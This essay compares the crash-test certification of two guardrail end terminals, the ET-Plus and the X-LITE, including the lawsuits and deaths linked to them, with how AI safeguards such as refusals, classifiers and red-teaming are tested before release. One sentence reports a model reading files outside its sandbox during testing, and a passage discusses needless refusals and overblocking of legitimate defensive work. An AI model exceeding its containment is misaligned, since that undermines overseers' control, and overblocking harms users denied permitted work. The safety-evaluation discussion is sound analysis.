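# Safeguards that pass certification and fail in use: what roadside hardware shows about monitoring AI

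## How guardrail ends and AI safeguards are tested before use

A guardrail is a steel barrier along the edge of a road that keeps a vehicle that has left its lane from reaching something worse, such as a tree, a utility pole or a steep slope. Along most of its length, it works by turning the vehicle back toward the road. But the rail can pierce a car that runs straight into its end, so highway departments fit an end terminal there, a device that absorbs the crash. Most American states will install a terminal only if it has passed a fixed set of crash tests. Two designs that passed, the ET-Plus and the X-LITE, were later blamed for deaths on the road.

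AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents also have safeguards, which are measures to stop the system from causing harm or assisting it. Examples include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. Developers test these measures before release, as laboratories test guardrail terminals. Road agencies have longer experience than AI developers with what happens once a safeguard is in use, when reports of failures come in and someone has to decide whether the original tests missed something.

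### What an end terminal does

Before the 1950s, many guardrails ended in a bent piece of sheet metal that often speared the cars that hit it, according to *Safety Analysis of Extruding W-Beam Guardrail Terminal Crashes*, a 2015 review by the association of state highway officials (AASHTO) and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). These blunt ends also anchored the rail poorly, so a car that struck within about 30 feet of the end could break through and continue toward whatever stood behind it. Engineers responded by sloping the end of the rail down and fixing it to the ground, which all but eliminated spearing but made rollovers more likely. Next came the Breakaway Cable Terminal, which used a steel cable as an anchor and posts that break on impact. It worked well in crash tests with large passenger cars in the early 1970s, but later tests showed that it tended to spear subcompacts.

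Much of the difficulty is that vehicles hit a terminal with very different amounts of energy. A vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 4,400-pound pickup carries roughly 770 kilojoules at 62 miles an hour and about half that at 44. The terminal has to be soft enough to slow a small car without injuring its occupants, yet firm enough to stop a heavy truck.

Extruding terminals slow a car by using its energy to deform the rail. Engineers at a Texas research institute designed the first, the ET-2000, in the 1980s, and FHWA accepted it in 1989. A steel head fits over the end of the rail, which has a W-shaped cross-section. In the original patent, *Guardrail extruder terminal*, the rail enters a feeder chute that narrows to a slot, the extruder throat. When a car hits the head squarely, it pushes the head along the rail. The throat squeezes the W flat, and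 the head bends the flattened strip around an arc so it comes out at the side, away from the car. Guide channels on the head help keep it in line with the rail, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *ET Plus Development History*.

When a car hits the end at an angle, it pushes the head out of line, the rail bends into a hinge, and the head swings aside and lets the car through. Engineers call this gating. It typically takes much less energy out of the crash than a straight hit does, so the car may still be moving fast when it arrives behind the guardrail, and the outcome then depends a good deal on what is there. The Texas institute, which developed the device, describes angled hits as more common than perfectly straight ones, so the kind of crash in which an extruding terminal can bring a car to a complete stop is the less common one.

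### Report 350 and MASH

Nobody can crash every vehicle into a terminal at every speed and angle, so a crash-test standard specifies a fixed list of combinations of vehicle, speed, angle and impact point, called the test matrix. The two standards that matter for terminals on American roads are Report 350, which the National Cooperative Highway Research Program published in 1993, and its 2009 successor, the Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware (MASH).

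In Test 3-31 of Report 350, for example, a 4,400-pound pickup runs into the end of the terminal at 62 miles an hour, in line with the rail. Test 3-30 sends a small car into the end, and Test 2-30 repeats the small-car crash at 44 miles an hour. Using both vehicles checks that the terminal is neither too soft for a heavy vehicle nor too firm for a light one. The laboratory then judges, among other criteria, whether the hardware did its structural job and how much danger the crash posed to the people inside. That danger depends partly on how sharply the vehicle slows, for which the standard sets limits.

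MASH made several of Report 350's test vehicles larger and heavier to match changes in American cars and trucks. It also changed the number of tests and the impact conditions, and made the pass criteria more objective. For terminals, AASHTO and FHWA single out the addition of shallow-angle impacts, which Report 350 did not specifically address. Neither standard specifically covers a car that slides sideways into a terminal or hits it with a front corner.

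A pass shows only that hardware met a particular set of tests, and a new standard can change the result. *Highway Safety* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites a 2010 study in which researchers retested hardware that had already met Report 350. Under the newer standard, MASH, 6 of the 21 tests ended in failure.

Hardware that passed an older test can also stay in use for a long time. The 2009 plan for introducing MASH let states keep installing hardware that had passed Report 350, so manufacturers had little reason to hurry. In January 2016, AASHTO and FHWA set 30 June 2018 as the date after which newly installed terminals should meet MASH. In March 2016, only two terminals tested under MASH had a federal letter, compared with 13 tested under Report 350. Terminals already at the roadside could stay, and FHWA officials told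 GAO that such hardware often remains in place for at least 20 years.

### From the laboratory to a state's approved list

GAO described how roadside devices were tested and reviewed in 2016. A developer (a manufacturer, a university or sometimes a state) took the device to one of nine accredited American laboratories, some of which were not independent of the companies and institutions whose products they tested. The laboratory ran the crash tests and decided whether the device passed. The developer could then send FHWA the design, the test report, photographs and video. FHWA staff reviewed the file and asked about anything unclear, but they relied heavily on the laboratory's decision and did not make their own.

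If FHWA is satisfied with the file, it issues an eligibility letter, which states that the crash-tested device qualifies for federal road money, and posts the letter on its website. State highway departments consult these letters when they draw up the lists of approved products that contractors choose from. Of the 44 states and territories that answered GAO's survey, 38 kept such a list, and 32 of those said that every item of roadside hardware on it had a letter.

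The letter concerns federal funding and does not guarantee that the device will protect people in crashes on the road. GAO found that FHWA issued the letters as a service to the states and that a device could receive federal money without one. A letter still looks like a licence, because federal money pays 80 to 90 per cent of the cost of most projects on the roads that qualify. Crash testing itself was FHWA policy but had never become a binding federal rule. GAO found the opposite belief widespread among state officials and in FHWA's own division offices. Four states told GAO that they had no written crash-test requirement because they thought the federal one governed. GAO pointed out that those states effectively had no requirement.

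Approval is the decision that a safeguard is good enough to use, whether a regulator, a buyer or the developer makes it. It is not obvious who approves a guardrail terminal, because the laboratory judges whether it passes, FHWA issues the letter, and the state decides whether to buy it. Each can reasonably assume that one of the others has examined the terminal more closely.

### The main kinds of AI safeguard

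The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that answer requests in text and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Their safeguards come in layers. The innermost layer is training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests or answer only the harmless part. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, can reinforce the training. Classifiers, which are filters separate from the model, look for dangerous material in requests and answers and block it. Beyond these filters, the developer monitors how people use the system and acts against accounts that abuse it. When a model works as an agent, the developer may also confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists much the same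 safeguards under the headings of alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

Developers can also restrict who gets the model. Anthropic sells one model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos, which has looser versions of some of those safeguards.

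Testing one layer of safeguards does not show how well all the layers work together, so when a government laboratory reports on a model, readers first need to check which safeguards were on. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a test run with the cyber safeguards off. The test measured what OpenAI's models could do in an attack on a computer network, so it does not show how well the safeguards would have stopped them.

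### How developers test them before release

Developers usually publish their tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, which runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

The simplest test is to give the model a set of harmful requests. Anthropic did this with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counted the share of answers that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67 per cent through the programming interface with no system prompt, and 99.53 per cent in Anthropic's own chat application with a system prompt. The same model therefore failed about 53 times in a thousand in the first setting and about 5 in the second. Neither figure includes the effect of the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds in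 actual use.

Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, had scored 96.34 per cent without a system prompt, so the new model, at 94.67 per cent, was slightly worse on this measure. Anthropic traced most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs, noted that it grades conservatively, and released the model. A terminal that misses a limit in Test 3-31 fails the test, but Anthropic itself decided what score was high enough to release the model.

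A model could score perfectly by refusing everything, so Anthropic also tests harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counts needless refusals. Classifiers can also block too much. Those on Fable 5.1 reached the maximum score on Anthropic's test for catching harmful cybersecurity requests, but they blocked more legitimate defensive work than those on Opus 5. Anthropic accepted the extra blocking because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. Designers of guardrail terminals face a similar trade-off between soft and firm. Other tests run for a whole conversation, in which a simulated user gradually tries to steer the model toward harm.

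A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the number of times a safeguard was needed. In North Carolina from 2000 to 2013, hitting a guardrail end was the most harmful event for a passenger vehicle in 5,615 crashes, of which 36, or about 0.6 per cent, were fatal. In a test of an AI safeguard, the exposure is known exactly because the testers wrote the requests. In use, it can be very large. A failure rate of 0.47 per cent would produce about 5 failures in a thousand harmful requests and 4,700 in a million, assuming that real requests resemble the test set, which they may not.

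Fixed sets of requests also fail to capture how people who want to misuse a model adapt. Developers therefore commission red-teaming, in which experts deliberately attack the safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It got no complete working attack from the model alone and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 candidate breaks, and Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts to assess them. A second firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to send the model 200 risky queries and obtained useful information on two.

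Anthropic concluded that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. It rates severity on its own scale, based on how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also says that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. This is a more modest claim than a pass and probably a more accurate one, but it gives a buyer less information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers similar topics, with sections on challenging prompts, jailbreaks and outside evaluations by the AI Security Institute.

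Government institutes can get more access to AI systems than private customers can. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models and safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and models without safeguards. The testers found weaknesses at both companies, including one so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture instead of patching it.

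Outside testing can also change the product before the public sees it. SecureBio tested OpenAI's latest flagship model for biological misuse (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The group received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the outer classifiers off, an early version of the model had rarely refused the requests in one of the group's tests. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November.

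### Who decides that an AI safeguard is good enough

Most AI safeguards have no official certificate. No agency issues an equivalent of the eligibility letter for guardrail ends, and no state keeps a list of approved safeguards. The nearest thing to an approval is usually the developer's own decision to release the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the most capable models, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic considers outside testers' findings when deciding whether to launch a model, but it makes the decision itself.

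AI safeguards are tested differently from guardrails, though the difference is easy to overstate. FHWA did not run the crash tests or rule on them either, and its letter was not binding. But no single manufacturer wrote the test matrix, and the state, as the buyer, could refuse the product. An AI developer chooses most of its own tests, sets its own threshold and sells directly to the public.

After release, incidents put an approval in doubt. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, though each law that uses the word sets its own threshold. Even a single event can be hard to classify. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model read files outside the sandbox that was supposed to contain it. Anthropic rated the event low in severity but still published it for transparency.

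## Two guardrail ends that passed crash tests and were blamed for deaths

The ET-Plus and the X-LITE each had a federal letter when people began to die in crashes with them. The dispute over the ET-Plus began with a design change that FHWA did not know about for nearly seven years. The dispute over the X-LITE began with deaths on interstates with speed limits above the crash-test speed.

### How the ET-Plus gained acceptance

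In the late 1990s, engineers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute redesigned the head of their first extruding terminal, the ET-2000. They kept the throat that flattens the rail but extended the plate that the vehicle hits, to suit both small cars and taller pickups. They also made the head lighter to reduce the force of the initial impact. Trinity Industries manufactured the new version, the ET-Plus, under an exclusive licence.

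In December 1999, the institute asked FHWA to accept the new head and sent the results of one new crash test, the end-on test with the pickup. It argued that this was the most critical test for the new head, that no other end-on test was necessary, and that tests on the side of the terminal were unnecessary because the anchor had not changed. Horne (2000), who ran FHWA's office of highway safety infrastructure, agreed on 18 January 2000. He allowed the ET-Plus head, almost 100 pounds lighter than the old one, on any ET-2000 system FHWA had already accepted.

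The approval therefore combined one test of the new head with several years of evidence about its predecessor. This was normal procedure under a 1997 policy, which let FHWA waive tests for hardware so similar to an accepted design that its performance was in little doubt.

### From five inches to four

The guide channels, which keep the head in line with the rail, were originally five inches wide, but Trinity had narrowed them to four by 2005. The institute and the company agree on that, but their records seem to differ on where the idea came from. According to the institute's history of the device, its engineers noticed that the rail had more room than it needed, concluded that a closer fit would keep the head straighter, and recommended the change to Trinity.

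*United States of America ex rel. Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries Inc* (Higginbotham, 2017), a federal appeals court opinion, describes a 2004 email that came out in court. In it, a Trinity executive estimated that a change would save $2 per terminal, or $50,000 a year, and wrote, "I'm feeling that we could make this change with no announcement." In the correspondence, the change was also expected to improve the terminal and was conditional on the institute's agreement, which its engineers gave, so the quotation looks more damning by itself than in context. The judge added that $50,000 was less than a tenth of one per cent of Trinity's gross profit, and thought it a weak motive for fraud.

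At the time, Trinity and the institute were also adapting the ET-Plus to a taller guardrail, 31 inches high, because more Americans were driving vehicles with a high centre of gravity. They used a head with four-inch guide channels in the tests of the taller system. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Eligibility Letter CC-94* (2005), which accepted that system, lists seven modifications, including the rail height, deeper spacer blocks and different posts, but not the width of the guide channels.

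The omission also mattered for the testing. Report 350 called for up to seven crash tests of a terminal, but FHWA asked only for those "likely to be affected by the design changes noted above". It settled on two without knowing about the narrower channels. In one, a small car hit the end of the terminal, and in the other, a pickup hit the side at the third post. According to the institute, the terminal in the small-car test had the four-inch head. Neither test had a pickup hitting the end, which the institute had in 1999 called the most critical test. An institute engineer later testified that this test did not need to be repeated because the changes to the head could not have altered the earlier pickup results.

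Trinity says it sent the institute a detailed drawing of the modified head, and that the institute mistakenly left the drawing out of its report to FHWA. The institute agrees. Joshua Harman, the competitor who later sued Trinity, could not find a copy of the drawing and argued that the jury could conclude that none had existed.

It was also unclear whether Trinity had to report the change. The president of its highway division testified that the company needed FHWA approval and had mistakenly failed to seek it. But Higginbotham saw a substantial argument that the policy covered only significant changes and let engineers judge which ones were significant.

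### Joshua Harman and the whistleblower suit

Harman had bought guardrail products from Trinity and installed them in the eastern United States. He had also manufactured competing terminal heads through two companies that failed. After Trinity sued him for patent infringement in 2011, he began to look into the ET-Plus. He drove across the country looking for guardrail crashes, acquired between six and eight ET-Plus heads and measured them.

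Harman (2013), in *Amended False Claims Act Complaint*, set out the dimensions he said had changed:

| Part of the head | In 2000 | From summer 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the guide channels | 5 inches | 4 inches |
| Gap through which the flattened rail leaves | 1.3 to 1.5 inches | 1 inch |
| Inside height of the feeder chute | 15⅜ inches | 14⅜ inches |
| Length of the feeder chute | 37 inches | 36¼ inches |

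Harman argued from these measurements that, with less room inside, the rail jams in the head, a failure he called "throat lock". In his account, the head then stops absorbing energy, and the rail either doubles over on itself or goes through the car. He also alleged that Trinity had changed the head again after the May 2005 crash test, so that the version it sold differed from the one the institute had tested. He cited a drawing dated four days after the test and a further shortening of the chute that July.

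In January 2012 Harman took his measurements, crash photographs and some of the heads to FHWA, where an official, Nicholas Artimovich, photographed and measured the heads. By Harman's account, Artimovich later confirmed under oath that he had not known of the changes before that month. Trinity met the agency in February and acknowledged the narrower channels, but said it had accidentally left them out of its submission and that the head tested in 2005 had them. Artimovich reviewed the test video and concluded that the head did have the narrow channels.

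On 6 March 2012, Harman sued Trinity under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over money obtained by fraud and keep part of what is recovered. He argued that Trinity had falsely certified every ET-Plus sold since 2005 as matching a design FHWA had approved. He asked for three times the government's losses, including the cost of replacing the terminals. The government declined to join the suit. A jury found for Harman in 2014, but the appeals court reversed the judgment in 2017.

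In early 2014 an investment manager drew up a prospectus for one of Harman's companies that described a recall of the ET-Plus as a billion-dollar opportunity. His financial interest is a good reason to check his claims carefully, but the central factual one was correct. Trinity had narrowed the channels, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) had not known. Whether the narrower channels hurt anyone is a separate question. Bloomberg reported that lawsuits linked the terminal to at least eight deaths, and Trinity denied that the 2005 version had a deadly flaw. *FHWA Requesting Credible Data on Safety of ET-Plus Guardrail End Terminal* (2014) stated that the agency was analysing 231 crash cases from Harman, and that no state highway department had reported a problem with the ET-Plus in a 2012 survey of all of them. By October 2014, however, Virginia had become the fourth state to drop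 the terminal from its approved list, according to the construction magazine ENR.

### A crash in Missouri

One of the better-documented ET-Plus crashes happened in March 2017, while Trinity's appeal was pending. A Missouri highway engineer sent FHWA photographs of the damaged car and terminal, and FHWA asked for a full investigation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published the results in *Special Crash Investigations* (2021).

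A 2002 Kia Optima with three people in it was heading south before dawn on a divided highway with a 65-mile-an-hour limit when it drifted off the right side of the road. One passenger told police she thought the driver had fallen asleep. The left front corner of the car struck an ET-Plus with four-inch channels. At first the terminal worked as intended, and the head flattened about ten feet of rail and pushed it out on the side away from traffic. Then the rail kinked at the entrance to the guide channels, tore and came away from the head. The loose end entered the car behind the left front wheel, passed through the driver's space and pushed back the front passenger seat. The car rolled onto its roof and came to rest on top of the guardrail, less than 45 feet from where it had hit the terminal. The driver lost his right leg and spent 65 days in hospital.

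The rail certainly caused the driver's injuries in this case, as the investigators matched it to each wound and rated their confidence "certain" every time. It is much less clear why the rail tore. It failed at the mouth of the part that Trinity had narrowed, which fits Harman's theory reasonably well. But the car hit the terminal with a front corner, which neither Report 350 nor MASH specifically covers, and a sideways push might kink the rail whether the head's channels are wide or narrow.

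The car's speed is unknown because investigators could not read crash data from that model. The driver was not wearing a seat belt, though a belt seems unlikely to have kept the rail away from his leg. The ground beside the first post fell away at a 46 per cent slope. The investigators recorded a rail height of 25.5 inches, about two inches less than the height for which the institute originally designed the ET-Plus, but the crash may have lowered the rail. Their report includes a standard warning against drawing general conclusions from a single crash.

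### The X-LITE

Tennessee was one of the states that moved away from the ET-Plus. Nashville Public Radio reported that the state was slowly replacing it with the X-LITE, a terminal made by Lindsay Corporation.

When a car hits the end of an X-LITE, the rail panels slide back over one another instead of being squeezed through a head. A slider at the first joint gathers the panels in turn, and each one adds friction, so the terminal resists more the further the car pushes it. *X-LITE NCHRP 350 TL-3 End Terminals*, a product notice in the trade magazine Roads & Bridges, claimed that the non-extruding design "reduces vehicle spearing associated with older technology".

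The Federal Highway Administration (2011) accepted the terminal in September 2011, in a letter to Armorflex International, the New Zealand company that had applied. The terminal had two versions, a flared one that angles away from the road and a tangent one that runs roughly parallel to it. The laboratory ran two tests on the tangent version, with a small car and a pickup hitting the end. FHWA agreed to waive five others because tests of the flared version or of an earlier model, the X-Tension, had covered them, or because they would be less severe.

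Two of the waived tests, 3-32 and 3-33, are relevant to what happened later. In these tests, a small car and a pickup hit the end of the terminal at 62 miles an hour and an angle of 15 degrees, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *NCHRP Report 350 Summary* (2014). Armorflex argued that these tests had always proved milder than the straight-on tests for terminals that let a car through at an angle.

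The small car in the tangent test met every criterion, but it travelled more than 66 feet behind the rail and rolled just over 50 degrees. In response, FHWA stressed the need for clear ground behind such terminals. It also reserved the right to withdraw its acceptance if "in-service performance reveals unacceptable safety problems".

### Seven deaths in three states

On 29 June 2016 Jacob Davison and Lauren Beuttel died when their vehicle struck an X-LITE guardrail end on Interstate 40 in Cumberland County, Tennessee. Three days later Wilbert Byrd died after hitting another where Interstates 75 and 24 meet. The state's transportation department concluded that the terminal had not worked correctly in either crash, according to the Knoxville television station WBIR. In October the department took the X-LITE off its approved list, citing "concerns about potential long-term performance issues"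 in impacts above 45 miles an hour, but it did not remove the terminals already installed.

About a week later, 17-year-old Hannah Eimers left Interstate 75 in McMinn County and hit one of them. The rail entered her car and killed her instantly. The state billed her family nearly $3,000 for the damaged guardrail and later apologised.

Sarah Weinberg died that December on Interstate 66 in Virginia. The state confirmed to NBC Washington that a rail had pierced her vehicle, one of three such cases in Virginia. Missouri reported two fatal crashes. By April 2017, seven people had died in six crashes across the three states, according to Roads & Bridges' *Tennessee to spend millions to replace guardrails after fatal crashes* (2017). In at least five of the crashes, the rail went through a vehicle on an interstate with a 70-mile-an-hour speed limit.

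Tennessee's transportation commissioner wrote to FHWA on 4 April 2017 that the X-LITE did not telescope consistently when vehicles hit it at more than 62.2 miles an hour, the standard speed for testing terminals. In some crashes, the end had separated from the rail and the exposed edge had pierced the car. In others, the panels had failed to slide, though nothing pierced the vehicle. The commissioner also criticised the installation instructions for not specifying how tightly to fasten the bolts, which meant that a terminal at the roadside might behave differently from the one in the laboratory.

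A vehicle at 70 miles an hour carries about 27 per cent more energy than the same vehicle at 62.2, and no test had required the X-LITE to absorb that extra energy. But drivers often brake before they hit something, so impact speeds can be lower than the speed limit. The bolts are a separate problem, since a badly fastened terminal could fail at any speed.

### Steve Eimers's campaign

Hannah's father, Steve Eimers, and relatives of Beuttel and Byrd wrote an open letter asking the president, the transportation secretary and the acting head of FHWA to withdraw the X-LITE's eligibility for federal money, which would in effect have stopped new installations. Eimers wanted Lindsay to suspend sales if the government did not act. He was one of five people who sued Lindsay, and he called for a national recall. Several states dropped the terminal after meeting him, though Tennessee and Virginia had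 already done so in 2016.

Eimers and the state agreed that the terminal should be removed from fast roads, but disagreed about Hannah's crash. He believed the X-LITE was defective and had killed her. A spokeswoman for the transportation department said the terminal had worked as intended and had impaled the car because of the angle of impact, Insurance Journal reported. The state blamed the terminal's performance only for the three earlier deaths. Officials in Virginia and Missouri did not make clear whether the terminals in their fatal crashes had performed as designed.

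FHWA re-examined its letter. *Information on Guardrail Terminals* (Alicandri, 2017), a memorandum from the agency's head of safety, reported that an FHWA expert not previously involved in the case had reviewed the original tests and found them in order. Early crash data from four states did not suggest that the terminal was unsafe either. Eimers disagreed, telling WBIR, "That's nonsense."

### What the manufacturers said

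Trinity defended the ET-Plus throughout. Its statement to ABC News expressed "a high degree of confidence" in the product and called Harman's allegations false and misleading (Trinity Industries, 2014). It pointed out that FHWA had examined the allegations and twice reaffirmed its acceptance, in October 2012 and June 2014. The engineers in Texas defended the narrower channels as an improvement. One of them, Dr. Bligh, testified that he had no doubts about the channels' effect and would have asked for more testing if he had.

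Lindsay likewise said that the X-LITE had passed its tests under federal criteria and remained eligible for federal money. Scott Marion, president of the company's infrastructure division, said that some impacts exceed what any safety equipment can handle, and that a death does not by itself show a defect. He said that no test can reproduce every combination of vehicle, speed, angle, road design, installation and maintenance. Lindsay also said that the X-LITE had reduced the number and severity of injuries.

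Tennessee's officials accepted much of this. The spokeswoman said that hitting anything at more than 70 miles an hour would probably be devastating, and that terminals "are not a pillow". The state's chief engineer told WREG, a Memphis station, that he saw no sign of wrongdoing by Lindsay. Officials were replacing the X-LITEs anyway because they had seen too many fail to telescope.

Marion's argument applies to every terminal on the market, so if the severity of the crashes alone explains the seven deaths, other terminals on similar roads should have pierced cars about as often. Checking that would require knowing each kind of terminal's exposure to traffic, but in April 2017 FHWA had no national figure even for how many X-LITEs were installed. It asked the states that month, and their answers, some of them estimates, totaled about 14,000.

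## What a passed crash test does and does not establish

Both terminals had passed crash tests, but getting from "it passed" to "it will protect people" takes five premises:

1. The terminal passed the tests that the standard calls for.
2. The test matrix covers the crashes that matter.
3. The terminals on sale are the same as the one in the laboratory.
4. Highway crews install and maintain them as the laboratory did.
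5. Whoever declared the pass was independent of the developer.

Most of the evidence comes from two federal reviews. In 2015 a joint task force of AASHTO and FHWA studied crashes into extruding terminals, including the ET-Plus. GAO's 2016 review left out the ET-Plus crashes because of the lawsuits, so its findings are about the certification system rather than that device.

### Which tests a terminal has passed

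GAO's auditors questioned all nine accredited laboratories, visited four of them and watched two crash tests. They also read 10 of FHWA's roughly 1,000 files on eligibility letters. They thought the individual tests were thorough and well documented. Each laboratory supplied a sample report, and all nine reports listed the pass criteria, gave the result for each and included at least 20 photographs.

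The weaknesses were in how tests were chosen and how results were interpreted. In 3 of the 10 files, the device had not gone through the full set of tests, and FHWA had kept no record of why it accepted the missing tests. FHWA told GAO that it had found the developer's or laboratory's reasoning satisfactory each time, and in 2015 it introduced a checklist for such decisions. One laboratory said a full-scale test costs about $55,000, which gives developers a reason to run only the tests they consider critical.

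For both of the disputed terminals, "passed the crash tests" meant that the terminal had passed some of the tests and the agency had been persuaded that the others were unnecessary. Ten files are too few to show how common this is.

Eight of the nine laboratories told GAO that at least a few tests require engineering judgement to decide between pass and fail, and one put the share as high as 30 per cent. Damage to the passenger compartment is the hardest to judge. In one test, a post sliced holes in the vehicle's floor. The laboratory called this a failure, though its staff thought MASH did not make clear whether it was one.

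The evidence for this first premise later became much stronger for the ET-Plus, because the four-inch version passed eight more Report 350 tests in 2014 and 2015. But those tests came from the same matrix, so they could not reveal a weakness in crashes that the matrix leaves out.

### Crashes outside the test matrix

The 2015 task force looked for such weaknesses in real crashes. FHWA gathered 1,231 cases from state highway departments, national crash databases, a safety group, the press and Joshua Harman. Its staff set aside cases with too little information to identify the terminal or judge how it had performed. As the work went on, they also set aside many milder crashes in which the terminal seemed to have worked. FHWA staff, nine state highway officials and three outside experts with no ties to manufacturers or the guardrail lawsuits reviewed the remaining 161 cases in detail. In May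 2015 the group met for two days to agree on what the crashes had in common.

They identified three kinds of impact that can defeat an extruding terminal. One is a side impact, usually after the driver has lost control and the car has begun to spin. A terminal has to push hard on a vehicle to stop it. The engine and crumple zone protect the occupants from that force at the front, but at the side there is little more than a door. The spin can also knock the terminal's head out of line early in the crash, making the rail kink, and the kinked section may then go through the door.

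In a corner impact, the car arrives almost straight on but hits the terminal with one headlight. Test 3-30 offsets the small car by a quarter of its width, but corner impacts are even farther off-centre. Because the terminal pushes back on one corner, the car turns, bends the head aside and kinks the rail where it enters the head. The head then stops absorbing energy while the car is still moving forward.

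The last kind is a nearly straight hit by a vehicle weighing more than 4,400 pounds or traveling faster than 62 miles an hour. Such a vehicle pushes the head along the rail for longer, which gives a small misalignment more time to grow until the rail bends. In two fatal cases, the rail entered the vehicle that hit the terminal. One was a Jeep Grand Cherokee on a road with an 80-mile-an-hour limit, and the other was a truck weighing between 10,000 and 14,000 pounds on a road with a 45-mile-an-hour limit.

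AASHTO and FHWA concluded that these problems also occurred with terminals other than the four-inch ET-Plus. Of the 15 crashes they used as examples, seven involved the four-inch ET-Plus, one involved an ET-Plus of unknown width, and seven involved other terminals, including the older five-inch ET-Plus and two competing designs, the SKT and the FLEAT.

One of the 15 bears directly on Harman's theory. A Chevrolet Tahoe struck a five-inch ET-Plus near its right headlight, and about 25 feet of rail passed through the head before the rail kinked at the entrance to the guide channels. A second kink farther along then pierced the driver's side. The rail in the 2017 Missouri crash also kinked at that entrance, so the Tahoe case shows that the rail can kink there without the narrower channels, though not that it does so equally often with both widths.

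The reviewers also found only one case among the 161 in which the rail seemed to meet high resistance inside the head, as Harman's "throat lock" would require. They thought a damaged section of rail had probably caused that resistance. This is fairly good evidence that throat lock did not cause most of the severe crashes they reviewed, but it is not conclusive, because they worked largely from photographs taken after the crashes and none of them was a certified crash reconstructionist.

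The finding that other terminals share the same weaknesses does not show that all terminals fail equally often. Side impacts could cause every terminal on the market to fail, and one could still fail three times as often as the rest. The 161 cases could not reveal such a difference because at least 131 involved some version of the ET-Plus, only 12 involved the two competing designs, and FHWA had picked the cases largely because they had ended badly. AASHTO and FHWA themselves warned that the sample could not give a failure rate for any terminal. The sample also could not show whether side and corner impacts are rare or happen regularly.

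In *Investigation of W-Beam Energy-Absorbing Guardrail End Terminal Safety Performance*, a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, Meng (2022) simulated a small car hitting an ET-Plus terminal at speeds from 60 to 70 miles an hour. Between 62 and 70, the car's peak deceleration rose from 14.5 to 15.3 times the force of gravity (g), and the speed at which it left the terminal rose from about 9 to 12 miles an hour. The modelled terminal performed slightly worse as speed increased, without suddenly failing. That is mildly reassuring for small cars, but a pickup carries far more energy, and Tennessee's concern about high speeds was with the X-LITE, a terminal that works differently.

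### Differences between the tested terminal and those on the road

The ET-Plus is the clearest case of a product that changed after approval, since Trinity narrowed the guide channels without FHWA's knowledge. In October 2014 an employee of Road Systems, a competitor, alleged in an email to FHWA that Trinity had changed the product again the previous year, altering the four-inch head to improve it (Durkos, 2014, *Field Guide for Identification of In Service End Terminals*).

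To check for a second four-inch version of the ET-Plus, FHWA engineers measured 1,048 terminals in five states with a tape measure and a carpenter's rule. *Task Force on ET-Plus 4” Dimensions* (Joint AASHTO-FHWA Task Force, 2015) reports that they found no sign of one. South Carolina knew when it had installed its terminals, so the engineers compared those installed from 2012 onward with the rest and found no statistical difference. The eight terminals used in the new crash tests were also typical of those on the road.

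Dean Sicking, a critic of the new tests, argued that the laboratory should have used heads with the worst dimensions that occur in practice. The Joint AASHTO-FHWA Task Force correctly answered that Report 350 calls only for a test article "representative of in-service installations". A pass is therefore evidence about an ordinary unit and does not show how the worst unit to leave the factory would perform. Some of the 1,048 heads had dimensions outside the design tolerances, and the task force could not determine whether an extra eighth of an inch would affect how they worked.

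Most states would struggle to notice a design change on their own. Of the 44 states and territories that answered GAO's survey, 12 did not require developers to report modifications to an approved device. FHWA asks for such notice, and in May 2015 it began to require crash tests of modified devices even if the original had passed under older guidelines, according to ENR's *Court Judgment, Tests Fail to Quell Guardrail Controversy*. The new rule closes one gap, but it works only if the manufacturer reports the modification, and that reporting failed with the ET-Plus.

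### Installation and damage

Besides the three kinds of impact, AASHTO and FHWA listed three installation conditions that can weaken a terminal: faulty assembly, maintenance or repair; badly graded ground; and poor placement. One crew had fitted the wrong cable bracket. Others had put terminals behind kerbs, or on curves, where the head lacks the straight rail it needs to travel along. The reviewers could not estimate how much any of these conditions had contributed to a crash, because laboratories test terminals only under ideal conditions.

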